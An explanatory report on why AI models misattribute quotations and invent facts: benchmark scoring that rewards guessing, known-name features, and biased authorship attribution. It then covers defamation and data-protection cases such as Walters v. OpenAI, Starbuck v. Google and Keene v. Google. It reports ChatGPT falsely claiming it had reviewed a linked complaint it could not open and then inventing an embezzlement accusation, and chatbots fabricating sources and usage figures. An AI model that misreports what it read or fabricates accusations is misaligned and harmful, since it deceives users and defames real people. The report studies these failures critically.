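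Miao and Kearns then deliberately increased miscalibration by repeating some training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut false output by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was significant in six of the eight configurations they tested. So the minimum rate of false output is not fixed, although their film records and short biographies are much tidier than the text that commercial models learn from.

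The floor also applies only to a model that has been trained solely to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and avoid errors. Kalai and colleagues stress that a system can also get below the floor by declining to answer. For example, a database of questions and answers that returns "I don't know" for everything else never produces an invented answer.

Invented references are a harder case for the argument. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and other researchers cite them, so most titles should appear many times in the training data, but models have been notorious for making them up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version published in *Nature*. They suggest that the errors arise because a neural network stores titles less reliably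 than a database would. That seems right, but it means rarity does not explain one of the best-known kinds of misattribution.

### Why later training doesn't remove the guessing

A model can get below the minimum error rate by declining to answer, yet further training doesn't teach it to decline more often. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of naming the right speaker earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one, WildBench, gave a little.

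In the 2026 paper, researchers had four models answer 4,326 factual questions, then applied a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. But when the researchers subtracted a point for each wrong answer, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that the share of questions it answered wrongly fell from 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy, even though it removed about two-thirds of the errors.

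This is good evidence that common tests favour guessing, but weaker evidence of how much guessing in commercial models the tests have caused, because that depends on how each developer trains and selects its models. OpenAI accepts in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that the architecture is at fault. On this view, a language model learns which words go together and has no access to the world, so it cannot detect when it lacks grounds for a statement, and no change in scoring will help. The strong form of this claim is hard to reconcile with the experiment just described. GPT-5's answers disagreed with one another more often when they were wrong, so the model's output carried usable information about when it was likely to be wrong. The objection is more persuasive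 as a warning that better scoring won't eliminate the problem, since two answers can agree and both be wrong.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews two further explanations. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. A model that can't answer every question correctly can still avoid falsehoods by declining some of them, so the proof contradicts Kalai and colleagues less sharply than it may seem to.

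The other explanation is that training on human feedback could encourage misattribution. Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A user who asks what Reed said about the bypass assumes that she said something, and so may rate an invented quotation above "I can find no such statement."

### Familiar names

Anthropic found part of the mechanism by which its model Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer, and one way it fails. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, influence one another while the model composes an answer.

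In Haiku, features that lead the model to decline are active by default when a user asks about a person or thing. If the name is familiar, as Michael Jordan's is, "known entity" features suppress these default features and the model answers. As IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* notes, this sometimes happens when it shouldn't, since a model can recognise a name without having the fact the user wants.

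The researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a landmark paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the model's refusal to answer, and it answered with a famous title from his field. The researchers also tested this mechanism directly by artificially activating the features for a known answer in a question about an unknown "Michael Batkin". The model then fairly consistently claimed that he played chess.

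If other models work this way, moderately well-known people are the most likely to be misquoted. A model will decline to quote someone it doesn't recognise and may quote a president correctly, but a mid-ranking minister or a respected academic can be familiar enough for the model to answer but not for it to answer correctly.

This account warrants some caution. Haiku is a small model from 2024, and the researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later models have also failed to decline when no familiar name was involved. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. All three invented an expansion, and Claude's was an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange. This one example doesn't refute the account, because the letters may have resembled something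 familiar, but it suggests that models don't reliably decline by default. A much larger test on quotations supports the same conclusion.

### Whose words models credit wrongly

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models credit some groups of authors more accurately than others. The researchers gave the models thousands of real quotations, each 5 to 30 words long, and asked who wrote them. The models could not search the web. Because models do better with famous authors, the researchers matched authors across groups by the number of Google results for their names, so that differences in fame would not be mistaken for effects of race or gender. They divided one set of 7,964 quotations equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and another of 7,656 equally among Asian, Black, Latino and white authors.

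On the set balanced by race and gender, GPT-5.1 named the right author 26.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 25%. GPT-5.1 gave no name for about 13% of the quotations and Claude for about 16%, so each credited roughly 60% to the wrong person. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, must have named the wrong person at least 80% of the time. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning in nearly all of the models, which may have made the results worse, and newer models have since replaced these. Even so, the models usually answered, although the quotations had no names attached and so no familiar name could have suppressed a refusal.

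Berman and colleagues suggest that a model with no memory of a quotation may attribute it to someone because it sounds like something that person would have said. This is the reverse of the councillor example, in which the model invented words for a speaker.

Every model credited white men most accurately. GPT-5.1 and Claude credited them correctly about ten percentage points more often than any other group, and accuracy was lowest for Black women. Nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for white authors as for Asian or Latino authors.

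Lower accuracy can mean more wrong names or more answers with no name, and only a wrong name is a misattribution. GPT-5.1 gave no name for 8.9% of white men's quotations, 11.2% of white women's, 15.8% of Black men's and 16% of Black women's. By subtraction, it probably credited white women's words to someone else about eight points more often than white men's. For Black men the difference was only about three points, because most of their accuracy gap came from answers without a name. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, but they suggest that the ten-point gap combines two different problems, wrong names and missing names.

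The cause of the gap is unclear. Differences in fame are unlikely to explain it after the matching, and counts of authors' names in a large training corpus produced a similar ranking to the Google results. The researchers also checked whether white authors' names appear beside their quotations more often online, but found little difference between groups in a subset of 3,188 quotations. The race labels are imperfect because two language models assigned most of them, but a manual check of 200 authors found only two errors.

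The study groups its results by true author, so it measures who loses credit but not who wrongly receives it. Someone worried about being credited with statements they never made would also want the second figure.

### Errors with the right document in view

A model that can retrieve a quotation and its source doesn't need to remember who said it. Berman and colleagues repeated their test after giving each model five quotations with their authors, including the one being tested. When asked directly for the author, the models were almost always right. If the search finds it, a model can read a remark that appeared in only one local newspaper as easily as the Gettysburg Address.

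The models named the right author less often when the researchers asked for a one-sentence summary of the quotation's context without asking who the author was. GPT-5.1 failed to name the right person about 4% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick failed for 15.1% of white men's quotations and 25.6% of Black women's, even though the correct name was in the prompt. Many of these failures were presumably omissions, which are defensible in such a short summary. When the prompt asked the models to mention the author "if relevant", they named the right one nearly every time.

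This is close to the easiest kind of retrieval, because each quotation came with its author's name. In a news article, the model has to work out who is speaking, which words are theirs and whether the article endorses them, and it can make a mistake at each step. The explanations below are inferences from finished answers, since outside evaluators rarely see what text an assistant had in its context.

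Articles often name a speaker once and continue with "she said" or "the minister added". Many search systems pass the model extracts, such as the 100-word passages in the ALCE benchmark, instead of whole pages. If an extract begins after the name, the model has to supply one, and it will most likely choose the most prominent person in the story or the question. The same can happen with a full article if it quotes several people. This would explain how Zelensky was credited with his economy minister's words "balanced and fair".

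A model may also treat a reporter's summary as the speaker's own words. Retrieval often returns several articles about one event, and the wording they share may be the reporters'. The speaker's original sentence may appear in only one of the articles, or in none. This probably explains the "stupid trade war" quotation attributed to Trudeau. Reporters had put only "stupid" in quotation marks, but ChatGPT quoted the whole phrase.

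Language models credit news outlets with their interviewees' views partly because of how search results are formatted. An assistant needs each page's address for its links, so the result identifies the outlet at the top, but it may name the person who made the claim only once, several paragraphs down. "According to ZDF" is then the easiest attribution to write, even when a researcher ZDF interviewed made the claim.

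Some errors begin when the assistant finds a page but can't open it because the publisher blocks access, the article is behind a paywall or the link is dead. The model may then have only a headline and a line or two of text, enough to show that a relevant article exists but not to report what it says. It can fill in the rest from memory and still name the outlet as the source. This may be how Gemini credited CBC News with its list of causes for the Los Angeles fires, though it may never have found a CBC page.

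Kalai and colleagues point out that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing when a search fails. Retrieval also makes it possible for a model to answer from memory and then cite a source that appears to support the answer. In research agents, it adds a note-taking stage at which a speaker's name can get lost.

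## Defamation claims over false attributions in the United States

Much of the US law on altered quotations comes from a dispute over a magazine profile that long predates chatbots. The main suits against AI companies instead concern invented accusations, often credited to a trusted source, and judges have only begun to decide them.

### Words the speaker never said

In 1983 *The New Yorker* published Janet Malcolm's profile of Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his post at the Sigmund Freud Archives. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that senior colleagues had treated him like an "intellectual gigolo", whose company they enjoyed in private but not in public. The phrase was not on her interview tapes, in which Masson had described himself as "a private asset but a public liability". Masson sued, and the case reached the US Supreme Court as *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991).

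The Court explained that a false quotation can injure its supposed speaker in two ways. It may attribute a damaging and untrue claim to them, such as a false confession to a crime. Its wording may also suggest a trait or attitude the speaker does not have, even if the facts are right. For example, a man who calls himself a gigolo sounds cruder than one who calls himself a liability, though both are describing the same treatment.

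A lower court had excused altered quotations that were a rational interpretation of what the speaker had said. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because readers take words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own. It also rejected Masson's proposal that any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar should count as a knowing falsehood, holding that the change must materially alter the meaning. The Court let five of the six disputed passages go to a jury, and Malcolm won at trial in 1994.

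This test would excuse many altered quotations that fail the EBU's standard of exact wording. For example, Perplexity changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" when quoting Sharon Graham, which means much the same and is slightly milder. A fabricated confession would be a far stronger basis for a defamation claim.

As a public figure, Masson also had to show what Malcolm knew. She had the tapes, so a jury could infer that she knew her quotations differed from what he had said. When an AI assistant alters a quotation, usually nobody at the company has seen either the original or the altered version. This has made it difficult for plaintiffs in the AI cases to show what the company knew.

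### Accusations credited to someone else

In US law, a person who repeats an accusation is normally as liable as the person who first made it, so adding "according to" is not a defence in itself. An important exception covers fair and accurate reports of official proceedings. A newspaper can report that an attorney general has sued a company for fraud, even if the attorney general turns out to be wrong.

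That protection does not apply if the attorney general never sued, because there is no official proceeding to report. An invented lawsuit therefore makes an accusation seem official without the legal protection that a real lawsuit would bring.

An institution falsely named as the accuser will rarely have a defamation claim of its own, because being said to have filed a lawsuit seldom makes it look bad. It may, however, have a claim under trademark law.

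### The lawsuit that ChatGPT invented

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued Washington state's attorney general, Robert Ferguson, over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, a friend of Walters who edited a gun-rights news site and sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs what happened from the logs.

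Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation and gave it a link instead. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When Riehl entered the link again, it apologised, said it had reviewed the document, and described a suit accusing the foundation's treasurer of embezzlement. On the next attempt, it named the treasurer as Mark Walters, who had never held the job.

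ChatGPT then produced text from the supposed complaint and a case number from an unrelated case. Riehl objected that none of this matched the document he had sent. ChatGPT replied that the document "appears to be a genuine legal complaint" by Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's head, against Walters. Riehl used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date, but assistants can still encounter pages they cannot open.

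Riehl phoned Gottlieb, who told him that the story was "completely made up". He never published it. Walters sued OpenAI a month later.

### Testing the claim premise by premise

A plaintiff suing for defamation must show that the defendant published a statement about them to a third party, that readers could take the statement as fact, that the defendant was at fault and, in most cases, that the statement caused injury. OpenAI contested several of these elements, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for the company without a trial.

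OpenAI first argued that nobody in Riehl's position could have taken the answer as fact. A line below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and the terms of use contained a similar warning. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open the link. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits not knowing whether a story is true and tells it anyway. He argued that libel law would be very different if a "liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough to avoid liability.

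Cason ruled for OpenAI. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), she held that, given these warnings, a reasonable reader who knew what Riehl knew would not have taken the answer as stating "actual facts". She also relied on Riehl's admission that he knew the output was false.

Riehl did not disbelieve ChatGPT as completely as this suggests. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged his testimony that he had at one point suspected ChatGPT of describing another lawsuit against Walters, found in non-public files. He searched online for the accusation and took about an hour and a half to rule it out. He could also check more easily than most people, because he had the real complaint and could phone the supposed accuser. A stranger thinking of hiring Walters would have had neither advantage, so the ruling is a poor guide to cases with less informed readers.

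Publication, in defamation law, means communicating the statement to someone other than the person it is about. One recipient can be enough. OpenAI had argued earlier in the case that ChatGPT's output is not publication at all, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts. Walters replied that OpenAI had made the statements to Riehl, a third party. The court refused to dismiss the suit and gave no reasons. Publication is harder to prove when plaintiffs or their lawyers typed the question, because they must then find someone else who saw the accusation, and the developer may hold the only records of who did.

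It would be hard to deny that ChatGPT's answer referred to Walters, since it named him to a friend. Whether a statement refers to the plaintiff matters more when a model merges two people. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, filed in 2023, the businessman Jeffery Battle complained that Microsoft's Bing search engine had combined his biography with that of a similarly named man who had a terrorism-related conviction. A developer can object that the damaging sentence was true of the man it described, but the plaintiff can reply that readers will take a single biography to be about one person. The dispute went to arbitration, so the court did not decide who was right.

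Fault is the hardest element for most plaintiffs to prove. A private person normally has to prove at least negligence, meaning the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew that the product invented facts. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that a company of OpenAI's size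 largely sets the industry standards by which it is judged, so it will probably always meet them, while smaller developers may not.

Walters also denied being a public figure in this case. He conceded some fame among gun-rights advocates, but there had been no public controversy about theft from the foundation before ChatGPT invented the accusation. He argued that a defendant cannot create the controversy that makes the plaintiff a public figure. Cason nevertheless classed him as a public figure because of his prominence in the gun-rights debate and the size of his radio audience. Walters's argument deserves more attention than it got, because an invented accusation will often concern something nobody had previously discussed, and a broad enough description of the "controversy" could impose the heavier burden on almost anyone with a following.

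Walters cited OpenAI's warnings as evidence of actual malice, arguing that a company that tells every user its product makes mistakes knows that it does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". OpenAI replied that actual malice must be shown for the particular statement, and that there was no evidence that anyone at the company knew about this one before Riehl saw it.

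OpenAI has the stronger argument under existing law. A newspaper editor can know that some of the paper's stories contain errors without knowing that a particular story is false. A plaintiff could still argue more narrowly that a developer knew from its own tests that its model nearly always invents the contents when it summarises a document it could not open. Knowing this about such a specific type of answer comes much closer to knowing that the answer in question is probably false. Cason found no evidence of that kind in Walters's case.

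Walters's claim of injury was the weakest part of his suit. Courts in many states presume harm from certain statements, including false accusations of crime, and Walters relied on that presumption. But he agreed in his deposition that he was not claiming any harm, and Cason held that this rebutted the presumption. Walters had also told a friend about the "massive publicity" the case had brought him. He could not recover punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, as Georgia law requires.

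It is unclear what a retraction would have involved. Unlike a newspaper, which can correct the article on its website, ChatGPT had no stored accusation to withdraw, and the only person who had received the accusation already knew it was wrong. When Riehl and Walters each entered the same questions the next day, ChatGPT did not repeat it.

### Starbuck's notices to Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and film-maker, sued Meta in April 2025 over statements from its AI assistant that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He and Meta settled that August, and he agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. In October he sued Google in Delaware over 22 AI-generated statements.

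Google's AI tools generated statements about Starbuck, including that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that the tools also fabricated their sources. Google does not claim that any of the statements are true.

On 24 July 2026, the judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* denied Google's motion to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). When deciding such a motion, a Delaware judge considers only the complaint, assumes its factual allegations are true, and asks whether the plaintiff's success is possible, not whether it is probable. The ruling lets Starbuck gather evidence, but it does not establish that Google defamed him. Google assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and the judge took no position on that question.

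The biggest difference from Walters's case is that Starbuck complained before the statements he is suing over were made. In December 2023 he posted on X about falsehoods from Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck wrote to Google again on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. The 22 statements date from 14 August to 17 October.

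Notice of this kind could establish the knowledge that Walters was unable to show. Google objected that Starbuck had not attached the letters to his complaint, so the court could not tell which falsehoods they identified. It also argued that its lawyers were not the people responsible for the output. A plaintiff who sues an organisation has to prove that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, so knowledge elsewhere in the organisation is not enough. Adams replied that the letters might have listed the same falsehoods and reached the right people, and that those people might have done nothing. That possibility was enough at this stage, but at trial Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence.

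The contents of the letters will therefore matter a great deal. If they described a false link to the Capitol attack, they would help show what Google knew by the time of the four later statements on that subject. It is harder to see how they would show that Google knew about an invented shooting, because a model can produce new falsehoods about the same man that an earlier notice did not identify.

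Starbuck could answer that Google had enough warning to stop its tools from making any criminal accusations against him. Google argued that he should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams did not require this at the pleading stage. One crude remedy is to block a person's name. In 2024 users found that ChatGPT would not produce certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he was guilty of bribery. Blocking a name also blocks accurate answers about that person and everyone who shares the name. A filter that blocked only accusations would do less damage, though it might also suppress true reports of wrongdoing by a public figure.

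### A chatbot's evidence against its maker

Starbuck also relies on output that Google's AI generated about itself. According to that output, the AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck could not claim the tool constantly produces falsehoods and then ask the court to believe its output on these points.

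Adams declined to assume that the AI was always wrong. On the limited record, the judge thought it possible that the tool tracked its users and could examine its own design. In the opinion, the judge described the theory of deliberate bias as "sensational", a word also used in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute (Calvert, 2026).

These admissions are close to worthless as evidence. A language model normally has no access to usage logs or to records of its developer's intentions. If asked how many people have seen a falsehood, it can make up a precise number, as ChatGPT made up a case number for Riehl. The alleged confession also attributes a plan to Google's executives, and nobody has identified a document or person as the source.

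Adams nonetheless relied on the user figure to infer that people other than Starbuck had received the 22 statements. Without it, Starbuck has a general allegation about his children and colleagues, and two unnamed people who approached him about accusations they had seen. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that finding those two could be a problem later. Google's records would be much better evidence than its chatbot's estimate, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

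Adams counted the allegedly fabricated sources as further support for actual malice, citing an earlier case in which a federal court treated fabrication as a possible sign of it. That inference is much weaker for a model than for a human reporter, who knows when a source is made up, because a model can invent one without anyone at the company knowing. Fabricated sources may be more useful for proving negligence, at least for plaintiffs who are not public figures. A program can easily check whether a link exists, so a developer that shows users dead links beside criminal accusations would need to explain why it didn't check them.

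Google relied heavily on Walters's case. Adams found that it did not control the outcome, mainly because Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including evidence about the warnings Riehl saw. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any warnings, and Adams would not guess what Google had shown its users. Delaware law also differs from the rule Cason applied because it does not require that the recipient believed the accusation. Walters also had not alleged prior notice or deliberate design.

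Google's remaining argument was that Starbuck had not alleged a recognised injury. It wanted the court to apply the law of Tennessee, where he lives and courts do not presume damages. Adams found that his alleged fear of an attack on himself or his family would be enough even under Tennessee law. This is much easier to show than a lost job or contract, but Starbuck still has to prove that his distress came from the AI statements and not from the threats he already received as an activist.

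### False claims credited to Wikipedia

The courts in the Walters and Starbuck cases said little about how a citation affects a false accusation. A federal judge in Illinois, Thomas Durkin, addressed the question on 14 September 2026 in *Keene v. Google*. While in prison for a drug conspiracy, James Keene helped the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene's memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

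In May and June 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, stated that Keene was serving life without parole. One stated that the sentence was for murdering three women. Google's system had probably confused Keene with Hall. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), each summary cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements.

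Google argued that users could easily have followed the link and discovered the error. Durkin was not persuaded that a link to correct information cures a false statement. He reasoned that a citation makes the summary look like a report of verifiable facts, so an ordinary reader has no reason to look further. This seems right. Developers add links partly so that users can check answers, but a link to a page that does not support an accusation can strengthen the case against them.

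Durkin also distinguished Walters's case, in which Riehl had pressed a chatbot for a summary after it responded that it could not read the document. Someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google is looking for a fact, and Google describes its search engine as a way to find "relevant and reliable information".

Google also had a disclaimer, which warned that AI Overviews "may include mistakes". Keene said his lawyers' test searches had shown no such warning, so Durkin left the dispute for later. The legal effect of disclaimers therefore remains uncertain. The warnings in Walters's case were persuasive because Riehl had seen them and had other strong reasons for doubt. A disclaimer that appears under both true and false answers does not help readers tell them apart, but it does give a sensible reader some reason to check a shocking claim. A rule that ignored warnings would also give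 companies less reason to include them. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reports that a German court has already held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews and that the company said it would appeal.

Durkin let Keene proceed with his claims over three of the four summaries. The fourth stated that Keene had a drug trafficking conviction, which is close to the truth.

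Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). He alleges that he complained to Google three times in 2025 and that the company apologised privately, blaming an unknown error by its AI. He says that on 15 June 2026 an AI Overview stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina. A summary from June 2025 had made the same claim.

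If Keene can prove this, he would have better evidence of fault than anything Starbuck has described publicly, because Google would have repeated a specific falsehood almost a year after Keene reported it. He will probably need such evidence, since the court is treating him as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. Even then, he would have to show that the people responsible knew the claim was still appearing or recklessly disregarded the risk. Google could answer that it tried to fix the error and failed.

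Some of Keene's newer complaints look weaker, including one about a summary that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", a description he disputes. Google can argue that this exaggerates a real criminal record without making it much worse. As of mid-October, Bot Mutiny had found no response from Google to the amended complaint.

### A company that lost customers

Wolf River Electric, a solar power company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over a false statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The company alleges that the pages Google cited did not report any such suit, and that customers cancelled contracts after seeing the claim.

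This false attribution is especially damaging because it names the attorney general as the accuser. A homeowner might ignore an anonymous complaint about a solar installer, but a lawsuit by the attorney general suggests that state investigators have looked at the evidence. Testimony from customers who cancelled because of the supposed lawsuit would help prove publication and show that readers took the statement as fact.

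Fault could be easier to prove as well. Wolf River, a local business, is less likely than Walters, a radio host, to count as a public figure. If it does not, it would have to show only negligence. The court would then have to decide what a careful developer does to prevent such errors, a question on which Walters offered no evidence. Wolf River could argue that a careful developer checks an accusation against the cited pages before displaying it. Google could answer that no check catches everything and that an occasional error does not prove a lack of care.

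No court is known to have ruled on those arguments. The latest development recorded in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a list of posts by the law professor Eugene Volokh, is that Google missed a key deadline and a federal court decided that the case should return to the Minnesota state courts.

Few libel suits over AI output have been filed in the United States. Volokh counted the eighth and ninth shortly before the Starbuck ruling. The plaintiffs in those two suits alleged that an AI system had mischaracterised something real, not that it had invented an accusation. Such claims are closer to *Masson*, since the court has to compare the output with an original and decide whether the difference changes the meaning.

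### Section 230

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post. Courts may not treat a provider or user of such a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Google is therefore not normally liable when its ordinary search results link to a defamatory page. The law does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the content.

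An AI developer can argue that its model only rearranges information from websites and users, much as a search engine displays extracts. Plaintiffs can reply that the model composes new sentences, which makes the developer at least partly responsible for them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated content would not be protected, but his remark was not a ruling.

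Misattribution makes it harder for a developer to claim immunity. If an AI Overview accurately copies a false sentence from Wikipedia, Google can plausibly argue that Wikipedia's editors provided it. Keene alleges that the cited page did not contain the sentence, which would make Google's own system the likely author. Immunity is therefore most plausible when a system accurately quotes a defamatory page and least plausible when it fabricates the quotation. A summary that distorts its source falls in between, and a court would have to decide whether the false part came from the page or the model.

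OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in its motion for summary judgment against Walters, and Google did not cite it as a ground for dismissing Starbuck's suit, so neither court had to decide whether Section 230 immunity covers AI output. The companies may have doubted that the defence would work, or preferred not to risk an unfavourable precedent when they had other ways to win.

### People who repeat the output

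Riehl shared the embezzlement story only with the head of the foundation. If he had published it on his website as true, Walters would have had a much easier claim against him than against OpenAI. Riehl knew the story was false, which is the plainest form of actual malice, so Walters would not have had to show what a corporation knew about one answer among millions.

Most people who repeat an AI system's accusation will believe it, but if the target is a private person, a court can still ask whether a reasonable writer would have checked it first. Journalism has familiar standards for checking, such as looking up the lawsuit or calling the person accused, so a plaintiff is less likely to lose for lack of a standard, as Walters did. A disclaimer that helps the developer is also evidence against a reporter who saw it and published anyway.

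A public figure would have a harder time winning. Under Supreme Court precedent, failing to investigate does not establish actual malice unless the writer had serious doubts about the story or deliberately avoided the truth. A writer who naively trusted the chatbot might therefore escape liability where a more sceptical colleague would not. This odd incentive comes from the general law on public figures and applies equally to a writer who trusts an unreliable human source.

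Section 230 might protect some people who repost AI output online, because it covers users as well as companies. The California Supreme Court applied it in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) to a woman who had reposted another person's message. A user who posts a chatbot's answer could argue that the AI company provided the content. If that is correct, the company cannot claim immunity for the same words. The user's argument would be weaker if the user's prompts had supplied the accusation or pushed the model to make it, since the user would then have helped create it.

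## Other legal claims: personal data, institutional names and false authorship

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Holmen would have struggled to sue for defamation in the United States, because he typed the question himself and so could not easily show that the statement had been published to anyone else. Other laws drop some of defamation's requirements, and they protect different people.

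| Claim | Whom or what it protects | What the claimant has to show | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data accuracy (EU) | A living person | An organisation processed inaccurate data about them and did not take every reasonable step to fix it | Order to correct or erase, fine, compensation |
| Corporate personality right (Germany) | The standing of a company or association | The defendant is responsible for an unlawful statement about it | Injunction backed by fines |
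| False designation of origin (US) | A brand, and buyers who rely on it | A valid mark, commercial use without consent, likely confusion | Injunction, damages, the defendant's profits |
| Trademark dilution (US) | A famous brand | Commercial use likely to weaken the brand or harm its reputation | Usually an injunction |
| False attribution of a work (UK) | A person wrongly named as author | A work that carries the false name and reaches the public | Injunction, damages |
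| Negligent misrepresentation (Canada) | A person who relied on a statement | A duty of care, a careless falsehood, reasonable reliance, loss | Damages |

### The right to accurate data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies throughout the EU and in Norway. It binds "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process information about people. Article 5(1)(d) requires them to keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify errors without delay. Article 16 gives individuals the right to demand corrections. Neither rule requires harm to a person's reputation, so both cover a wrong birthday as well as an invented murder. Breaches can cost a company up to 4% of its global annual turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*.

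The Vienna-based privacy group noyb took Holmen's case to the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) points out that ChatGPT got his home town and the number of his sons right, and that the age gap between the two supposed victims, given as 7 and 10, was close to the real gap between his own children. Those details made the story more believable to anyone who knew him. Holmen had already complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model, to restrict the processing of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine.

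noyb also treats OpenAI's own warnings as an admission. If the company concedes that output may not accurately reflect real people, the argument goes, it concedes that it cannot comply with the accuracy rule. Walters tried something similar in Georgia and lost, but the argument is stronger under the GDPR, where accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. It is still not conclusive, since a company that has taken every reasonable step can produce an error without breaking the rule.

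The complaint has since gone to the Irish Data Protection Commission, the regulator that noyb was trying to avoid. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment normally leads. noyb argued that OpenAI's Dublin office had no real power over ChatGPT and that the company had probably opened it to benefit from the commission's "protection by inaction". The commission was the lead authority by 30 June 2025, according to noyb's case record. The record still lists the complaint as pending, a year and eight months after filing.

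### Correcting something that nobody wrote down

A language model has no record of a person that can be opened and corrected, the way a hospital can correct a patient's birth date. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes an earlier case in which a chatbot falsely described a veteran court reporter as a criminal by mixing him up with the cases he had covered. The reporter's articles may have been accurate and correctly signed, so a developer who searched the training data for the false accusation could have found nothing to delete.

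noyb had run into this problem in 2024, when it complained about a wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it could look him up on the web, which achieved much of what a correction would have. Dawn (2025) reported that noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system. That is doubtful, because the model may never have stored a story about Holmen and may have composed one from his name and the usual pattern of crime reports. But noyb's practical worry is sound, because the same model could produce the same story again when search is off or finds nothing.

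Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, could make the false answer less likely. But to make the model accurate about Holmen, OpenAI would have to train it on facts about him, and as a private person he probably does not want that. Training the model to decline questions about him would serve him better. With either approach, a differently worded question might still produce the accusation.

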